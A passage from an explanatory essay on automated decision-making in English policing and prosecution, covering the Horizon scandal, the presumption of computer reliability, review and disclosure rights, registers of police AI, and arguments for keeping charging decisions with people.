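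Records also have to outlast the software, because a person may appeal against a conviction decades later, when the supplier no longer exists. Some Post Office convictions that relied on data from the Horizon computer system were quashed about 20 years later. CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) covers replacing or retiring a system as well as buying and using it.

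### When courts presume that the computer is right

In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches across Britain. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting, and in England and Wales it prosecuted sub-postmasters itself. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on evidence from the faulty system.

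A recent change in the law had made it easier for prosecutors to use computer records as evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office had supported the change, telling the commission that the rule was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

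Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must then prove that it was working. But sub-postmasters had to find a fault in Horizon, a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine. As Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* recounts, many blamed the computer but couldn't prove it, and the Post Office didn't disclose the faults. A civil case brought by 555 sub-postmasters exposed them, and in 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the remaining convictions by statute.

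A presumption like this can mislead prosecutors even when the computer system is usually right. Suppose an accounting system covers 10,000 branches, 50 managers steal in a year, and the software wrongly shows a shortfall in one branch in 200. It is correct for 99.5 per cent of branches, but it reports roughly 50 real shortfalls and 50 false ones. Prosecutors see only the branches with reported shortfalls, so about half of the managers under suspicion are innocent.

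*Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, a 2024 article in the Digital Evidence and Electronic Signature Law Review, argues that proper disclosure could have prevented the Horizon convictions without any change to the presumption. The Court of Appeal's 2021 judgment supports this argument. In quashing 39 convictions, the court found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and failed to disclose them. But disclosure works only if someone has kept a record of the faults. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it, and that campaigners had pieced the details together. He complained that the Post Office was nonetheless opposing the first Capture appeal (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*,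 2026). Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) shows that the dispute was still going on in June.

### Reform that hasn't arrived

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption, but it doesn't appear to have published a response. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, including by AI, and exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages, video and breathalyser readings. The reform would then cover the face match used to identify a suspect, but not the shop's footage. The barmaid's AI-drafted statement is harder to classify, because software generated the words but a court would treat them as her evidence since she signed them.

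The main argument against reform is that requiring proof that every system worked could overwhelm the courts, because computer evidence appears in a great many prosecutions, including very large numbers of driving cases. In March 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that largely avoided this problem. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. The court would have needed to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable only in the remaining cases. The Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, said that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned.

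Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. According to Hansard, Arbuthnot had the impression that the government would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. New rules could make a challenge easier, but he pointed out that the presumption would remain. It still appears to be the law as of December 2026.

Horizon reported false shortfalls because it was faulty, but an AI system can produce false output while working as designed. This may be the case when a face search lists an innocent man first, or when a language model adds a false detail. Proof that such a system was "operating correctly" therefore wouldn't show that its output was true. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the presumption is out of date for systems that produce probabilities,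 and that defendants lack the expertise to challenge them. A court needs to know how often the system's output is wrong in cases like the one before it.

Neither keeping the presumption nor abolishing it would help Owen directly. The police closed his case, so his score was never evidence in a trial.

### Can Owen ask for a review?

Victims in England and Wales can ask for a review of some decisions not to prosecute. The right grew out of *R v Killick* (2011), in which the Court of Appeal said that victims shouldn't have to go to court to get a review. Since 2013 the Crown Prosecution Service has run a scheme for cases in which its prosecutors decide not to charge or later end all the proceedings. A prosecutor with no earlier involvement looks at the decision first, and a victim who is still dissatisfied can ask for an independent review by a specialist unit.

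The police have a separate scheme for reviewing their own decisions not to charge, but it applies only if they have identified a suspect and interviewed him under caution. Screening tools are used before that stage. If the police interview Ryan and then drop the case, Owen can ask another officer to review the decision. If the software closes his case the next morning, before any interview, he can't use the scheme.

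A prosecution for battery must normally begin within six months of the offence, so if a review upholds Owen's complaint in the seventh month, the police can no longer charge Ryan with battery. Actual bodily harm has no such limit.

Owen could still complain about how the police treated him, or use his rights over automated decisions if closing his case counted as a significant decision. He could also ask the High Court for judicial review, but judges seldom interfere with how police use their resources, and a review would cost far more than his dental treatment. Under *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v DSD* (2018), victims can claim damages for seriously defective investigations of serious violence. That case concerned rapes and sexual assaults by a taxi driver, and a single punch would probably not be serious enough. A Dutch victim can complain to a court of appeal even without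 a police interview, although the court can hardly order the prosecution of someone nobody has identified.

Extending the police scheme to cases closed at screening would take little staff time. Kent's tool left about 4,500 cases unallocated in its first six months. If one victim in ten had asked for a review and each review had taken 15 minutes, the force would have needed about 113 hours, or three weeks of one officer's time. The reviewer would have to read the report and speak to the victim, since running the software again on the same answers would produce the same score. Owen could expose the mistake simply by saying that the barmaid had given the police a name, but only if the force tells him it closed his case for lack of a suspect.

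### Can Ryan contest the charge?

Ryan's position is almost the reverse, because he will get a hearing but has few ways to stop the case before trial. His solicitor can write to the CPS, which must keep the case under review and drop it if it no longer meets the charging test. Writing to the CPS is probably his best chance, because a prosecutor can look at the whole file again and reconsider the public interest.

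The courts consider challenges on narrower grounds. If the case goes to the Crown Court, Ryan can apply to have the charge dismissed because the evidence is too weak for a proper conviction. In the magistrates' court, he generally has to wait until the prosecution has presented its evidence. A judge can also halt a case as an abuse of process if a fair trial has become impossible, or if the authorities have behaved so badly that it would be wrong to try him. Judicial review of a decision to prosecute is rarer still. The House of Lords held in *R v Director of Public Prosecutions, ex parte Kebilene* (1999) that it requires dishonesty, bad faith or some other exceptional circumstance.

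None of these routes works well against a charge that a prosecutor approved in thirty seconds. On an application to dismiss, the judge examines the evidence, which may be strong even if the prosecutor never read it. If the evidence includes the invented line about Owen's arms, the charge will look stronger than it is, and Ryan's lawyer must discover that the line is false before challenging it. The CPS's mistaken reliance on *R v J* didn't help the boy it was prosecuting, because the judges decided the error made no difference. A breach of data protection law could give Ryan a complaint against the prosecutor, but no reported case appears to have decided whether such a breach would end the prosecution.

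Ryan may not even know that the police used AI. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecution must disclose unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining its case or helping the defence. An earlier AI draft that differs from the signed statement could easily meet that test. But English law doesn't specifically require police to declare that software wrote a statement. In the magistrates' court, the Act's disclosure duty arises only after a not-guilty plea. If Ryan pleads guilty at the first hearing, as many defendants do, he may never see the draft.

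The Home Office's plan to let AI sort and summarise evidence deals with a different problem. In Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, the criminal lawyer Rebecca Smart warns that people could treat flawed automated results as neutral and beyond challenge unless accountability is clear. Labelling each document with the tool that drafted it would cost almost nothing and would give Ryan's solicitor a reason to ask for the recording before advising him how to plead. Utah already requires something similar for police reports.

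### Registers of police AI

People can challenge a tool only if they know it exists. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, the 2022 survey of software in British criminal justice, found no comprehensive list of the technology in use. Its researchers had to rely on freedom of information requests, news articles and conversations with police officers, and often couldn't learn enough to evaluate a tool. A House of Lords committee called for a compulsory register of police algorithms that year. Britain has a national standard for publishing records of algorithmic tools, but it is compulsory only for central government bodies, so police forces have been free to leave their tools out. The register PoliceAI has promised could provide much of the missing information if every force has to use it.

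London shows why the promise may need to be backed by law. In a November 2026 report covered by LBC, Marina Ahmad credited the Metropolitan Police with a substantial set of internal rules on AI. But the force wrote most of them and can relax them at will, and the outside bodies that examine its work can rarely make it stop. Ahmad called for legislation and an independent regulator. A voluntary register would have the same weakness, because a force could leave out the tool most likely to cause it trouble.

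The Dutch register, as its entry on the online fraud tool shows, is more useful to the public than the EU's own database will be. Under the AI Act, suppliers must register high-risk police systems in a section of the database that only the European Commission and national authorities can read.

Even a complete register describes tools in general, but Owen needs to know what happened in his case. An entry for a screening tool might give its purpose, its supplier and its error rate, but it wouldn't show that somebody had answered "no" to the question about a named suspect. When the police write to tell Owen they have closed his case, they could link it to the register by including the tool's name, version and register entry, and the answers that produced his score.

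## Why keep a decision with a person if the machine is as accurate?

Suppose a police force has fixed everything that went wrong in Owen's case. Its software's mistakes are now no more frequent or serious than those of a good detective or prosecutor. The force keeps full records, and anyone who asks gets a review. Some people would still object to letting the software decide. If they are right, the reason must be something other than accuracy.

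At screening, the software is "as accurate" as a person if it is wrong no more often about which cases the police could solve. The decision whether to charge Leanne over £19 of food has no correct answer to check against, so "as accurate" there means only that experienced prosecutors couldn't tell the software's decisions from a colleague's.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers the arguments for a general legal right to have a person decide, like the one in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, and finds that none justifies it. He instead suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by software that doesn't rely on flawed data and respects due process, privacy and equality. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the right has failed, and proposes other ways of involving people before, after and above the automated decision.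 But Huq makes a large exception for decisions with an ethical element, which he thinks machines aren't fit to make. An argument that doesn't justify a general right may still be a good reason to keep a particular decision with a person.

### Judging Ryan by what other men did

*Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020) imagines an American officer who stops a car for rolling through a stoplight. Her computer shows a prediction that the car is carrying drugs, from a model known to be right 80 per cent of the time. Berman argues that the prediction doesn't entitle the officer to search the car, and that no level of accuracy would. In her view, the legal requirement for individual suspicion protects dignity, autonomy and fair procedure as well as reducing mistakes.

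Simmons (2016) argues, against this, that better predictions would mean fewer searches of innocent people. If officers' hunches were right in 40 searches out of 100 and the model's predictions in 80, refusing to use the model would mean 60 fruitless searches instead of 20. That is a lot of harm to accept for the sake of dignity, especially as it falls on innocent drivers. But if the officers were as accurate as the model, this benefit would disappear, and Berman's objection would still need an answer.

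People generalise too, as when a detective distrusts a nervous suspect because of what other nervous suspects had done. Huq uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to distinguish two kinds of evidence. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, assumes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been red.

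Suppose 90 per cent of men with Ryan's age, record and drinking habits who get into an argument at that pub end up hitting someone. A model that charged him on this basis would have charged him even if he had walked away, whereas the shop's camera would have filmed him throwing a punch only if he threw one. Huq accepts that this difference can matter when the state assigns responsibility for a past act, but he sees it mainly as a loss of deterrence, which concerns the state and not the individual. He seems to dismiss the individual's interest too quickly, because Ryan surely has an interest in being able to avoid a charge by not hitting anyone.

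Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, bases her account of the right to be "treated as an individual" on a similar idea. She describes an American appeal over the sentence of Charles Shonubi, who had smuggled heroin on eight trips. Prosecutors estimated the total he had carried using the amounts customs had seized from other smugglers at the same airport. The court sent the case back because the figures related to drug trafficking generally and "not to Shonubi specifically".

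Jorgensen would allow statistical predictions in criminal justice if people can know which facts count against them and can choose to avoid those facts. Any burden they can't avoid must be fairly shared or bring the same people a greater benefit. Durham's reoffending tool, which used age and postcode, probably wouldn't meet these conditions. Jorgensen thinks the most common uses in bail and street crime don't meet them either, but that tools aimed at white-collar crime might. She is mainly concerned with suspects, but she describes the right as a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits as well as its burdens. Owen could use that claim against Kent's formula, since he had no control over whether he could name his attacker.

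None of this rules out software that reads Ryan's own file and compares his account with the footage. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, goes further, arguing that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. Geddes, in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, objects that predictive algorithms replace careful evaluation of a person with knowledge about populations. Both objections are convincing against a risk score but weaker against a language model that can take account of a detail nobody anticipated. A prosecutor with twenty files to finish by evening may also give Ryan less individual attention than the model would.

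### Whose mercy?

A prosecutor might let Leanne off because her son was hungry. Huq thinks the hope of mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision, since nobody is entitled to mercy. But the public may still want prosecutors to be able to show it.

A force can tell a machine to make exceptions, such as not charging a parent who takes less than £20 of food for a hungry child. That would help Leanne, and every parent like her would get the same treatment. It wouldn't help a carer who took food for the elderly man she looks after, because whoever wrote the rule hadn't thought of her. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues more generally that we should particularly want individual discretion when morally relevant facts are missing from the data.

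In *Wat doet het ertoe dat je een mens bent?* ("What does it matter that you are human?"), Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex (2023), who all worked at the Dutch police's AI lab, imagine software that ranks fraud reports partly by how much money the victims lost. The police also care how vulnerable a victim is, but a learning algorithm may treat vulnerability as noise and ignore it.

A current language model is less likely to make that mistake. Given the carer's file, it would probably notice the resemblance to Leanne's case and could recommend leniency without a specific rule. But the company that trained it and the force that wrote its instructions have both influenced how lenient it is. If a prosecutor spares Leanne, her superiors can ask why and tell her to be stricter next time, whereas the model's leniency may come from a choice that a software company made for customers in many countries.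 Prosecutors could meet much of this objection by writing the instructions themselves, testing how the model applies them, and publishing the instructions and test results.

Human mercy can also be unjust, because a judge who is free to be kind to one defendant is free to be harsh to another. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines. Huq reports that differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and that some studies found wider racial gaps.

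Removing the inconsistency, however, can change how many people are charged. Suppose prosecutors see 100 cases exactly like Leanne's and, because they disagree with each other, charge 50. A perfectly consistent system would have to charge all 100 or none. Whoever sets it up has to choose between those two policies, neither of which the prosecutors as a group had followed, and can't use the system's accuracy to decide.

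### A hearing, and someone to blame

Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq would still rather improve the data and the software, which would help everyone with the same problem, than give everyone a person to talk to. Reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and the people who ask for a review may be those with the most money or education rather than the best case.

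*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. The two can support each other, because each successful challenge shows an office something it needs to correct.

A hearing before a person isn't always more respectful. Huq points out that it can mean having a powerful stranger air your failings, judge you in a hurry and perhaps take a dislike to you. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese cites eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. A suspect has far more at stake than a disappointed buyer and can't choose to deal with someone else. Still, Leanne might find it easier to type that her son hadn't eaten than to say it to a police officer.

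Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so pointing out people's flaws doesn't settle the matter. One of these considerations may be the wish to have someone to blame. Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex compare two systems for assessing a suspect's risk. In System A, an expert writes down how the relevant facts combine and a programmer turns this into software, so both can answer for the result. System B learns from old assessments, written by people who didn't know a machine would learn from them. Its data scientist can show that it performs well but can't explain why its choices are reasonable, and its users may not be experts, which leaves a "responsibility vacuum". Kent's tool shares features with both systems, since its formula came from old cases but experienced officers wrote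 its public-interest questions.

A police force could fill much of this gap as an institution. If a chief constable tests System B, publishes the results and decides to use it, she can defend that choice or lose her job over it. Huq adds that officials give no reasons for many of their decisions, and that a machine's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. That may be enough when the force closes a minor case. But if Ryan faces a charge, "our system is usually right" doesn't tell him why it rejected his claim of self-defence. A language model could write him a proper answer, but he would also need someone in the prosecutor's office to accept that answer as their own and drop the charge if the answer turns out to be wrong. This demand for accountability is separate from the claim that AI output can't be an authoritative charge.

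Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex also note that people struggle to explain why a police dog seems acceptable and an autonomous robot dog doesn't. Like the robot, a police dog can't give reasons or take the blame, but it has a handler. If that explains the difference, people may object more to having no one visibly in charge of a machine than to its independence.

### Officials who can refuse

The state needs people to carry out its decisions, and people can refuse. A government that wanted to prosecute everyone at a peaceful protest would need officers to arrest them and prosecutors to charge them, and some would say no. On this view, every use of state force should require a person's consent.

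Huq describes slowing the state down as a related benefit of human involvement. With automation, each use of power takes less effort, so the state may use it more. His example is a military drone that can kill without a human decision. In charging, an office that can read only 100 shoplifting files a day has a reason to leave the pettiest cases alone. It loses that reason if its software can read 10,000.

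But someone who can refuse an unjust order can also refuse a just one. A sergeant who thinks pub fights are a waste of time can block Owen's case as easily as a conscientious prosecutor can block a bad charge. People use their discretion unevenly, so they may not refuse the right things. It would also be absurd to ask for a person's consent each time software skips an empty minute of video.

The argument is much stronger for arrests and charges, especially if a government could order them in large numbers. Parliament could limit how many charges software may bring, but a later government with a majority could repeal that limit more easily than it could replace thousands of unwilling officers and prosecutors.

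### The same mistake in every town

Suppose 100 prosecutors decide 10,000 cases and get 5 per cent of them wrong, and a national system decides the same cases with the same error rate. Each makes 500 mistakes. The prosecutors' mistakes are scattered, because one distrusts teenagers and another misreads phone records. The system's mistakes all occur in the 1,000 cases where a witness spoke through an interpreter, so it gets half of those cases wrong, whichever town they come from. The prosecutors would get only about 50 of those cases wrong if their mistakes were spread evenly.

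The usual reply is that a single system is easier to fix. Huq argues that improving a machine lets officials reduce bias centrally, whereas changing the habits of 100 prosecutors could take years. One update might correct the fault in every office overnight. The pattern may also be easier to spot than 500 scattered mistakes, provided someone records which witnesses used interpreters and checks whether the decisions were right.

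An update doesn't reopen old cases, though, and a bad update would spread just as fast. The prosecution service could protect itself by having experienced prosecutors decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. If the prosecutors kept disagreeing with the system in cases involving interpreters, the service would have reason to investigate.

### What the public accepts

Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, tested how people react when police rely on an algorithm. In November 2020 they gave each of 642 people in the UK one of eight short stories, chosen at random. In half the stories a sergeant decides whether to stop and search some suspicious men, and in the other half an inspector decides whether to send more officers to a crime hotspot. The officer relies either on experience or on an algorithm, and the decision either succeeds or fails.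 A successful search finds items that someone could use to commit a crime, and a successful deployment cuts crime by 16 per cent.

The table shows average trust in the decision, with zero as the average for everyone. The standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary, is about 0.84.

| Story | Officer's experience | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and search | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Crime hotspot | 0.19 | −0.41 |

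Across both stories, people trusted decisions based on an algorithm less, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Nearly all of that difference came from the hotspot story, where the gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Hobson and colleagues write in their abstract that people also saw the algorithm's decisions as less fair, but the overall difference in fairness could have been due to chance. In the stop and search story, people rated the algorithm slightly fairer than the officer. The researchers suggest that the British public may be particularly aware of human bias in these searches.

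In the experiment, whether the story ended well affected trust more than whether an officer or an algorithm made the decision. Among people who read about an algorithm, those whose story ended well were more supportive of police using algorithms in general, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An officer took the final action in every story, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a machine acting alone. It also took place a few months after an algorithm had downgraded almost 40 per cent of A-level exam results in England, which may have lowered trust.

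Schiff, Schiff and colleagues' *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* reports a larger experiment, run with 4,198 Americans between November 2021 and January 2022. Every participant read about a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool, so the results can't show whether they would have preferred a person. Depending on the version, the agency was either the local sheriff's office or the FBI, the tool either predicted where crime would happen or looked for police misconduct, and the agency either admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully or didn't mention this.

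People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use AI responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for the plan hardly differed, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI, both slightly below the neutral score of 3. The tool's purpose made no difference on average, though Republicans leaned towards using it to predict crime and Democrats towards using it to detect misconduct. An agency's admission that it lacked resources and expertise had no detectable effect on support or trust.

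That last result shows why public opinion can't settle what is right. An agency that can't use its software properly is more likely to harm people, whether or not the public takes this into account. The British participants also rated decisions as fairer when they succeeded, although the sergeant knew no more before a successful search than before an unsuccessful one. How a decision is explained can also change how just it seems. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), people judged automated decisions more harshly when the explanation compared them with an earlier case than when it showed how different facts would have changed the result.

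Opinion is better evidence of how people will respond to the police. Huq cites research linking the chance to be heard with later obedience to the law, though he notes that other researchers have recently challenged it. If people distrust an algorithm that sends officers to their street, they may stop reporting crimes or helping with enquiries, even if the algorithm works. A police force has to take that risk seriously, but such attitudes can change. Huq suspects that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to our children.

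### Five tests for a decision

The arguments that still hold after these replies apply much more to some decisions than to others. They suggest five things to examine before handing a decision to a machine.

1. *Severity.* How much could one mistake cost the person who suffers it? Dutch government guidelines, which Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex quote, call for stricter rules as an algorithm's impact and autonomy increase. An average over thousands of cases can hide the one woman who spends five months in jail.
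2. *Reversibility.* Can anyone undo the decision, and for how long? The police can reopen Owen's case at any time, but that is little use once the shop's camera has recorded over the footage. A review has to happen before then.
3. *Visibility of errors.* Would a mistake come to light if nobody looked for it? A wrongful arrest usually would, but a wrongly closed case usually wouldn't. The promise to correct a fault everywhere is worth little if nobody can see the fault.
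4. *Need for value judgement.* If several experienced people agree on the facts of a case, do they still disagree about what to do? More data won't resolve that kind of disagreement. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context.
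5. *Ease of challenge.* Will the person affected learn of the decision, understand it, and be able to reach someone who can change it? Huq's worry about who appeals means that a force should check who actually uses the procedure. If only people with solicitors do, it isn't easy.

A decision that does badly on one of these tests doesn't necessarily need a person to make it. If mistakes are invisible, a detective's are as hidden as a machine's, so the force needs random checks whoever decides. If a decision is hard to challenge, a clear letter and a reviewer with authority to change it may be enough. If a mistake would be severe or irreversible, it makes sense for a person to check the decision before it takes effect, but only if that person has a real chance of catching the mistake.

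The need for value judgement is different because someone must choose which values count. Parliament can make that choice in advance for speeding, but a similar rule for food theft would probably leave out the carer.
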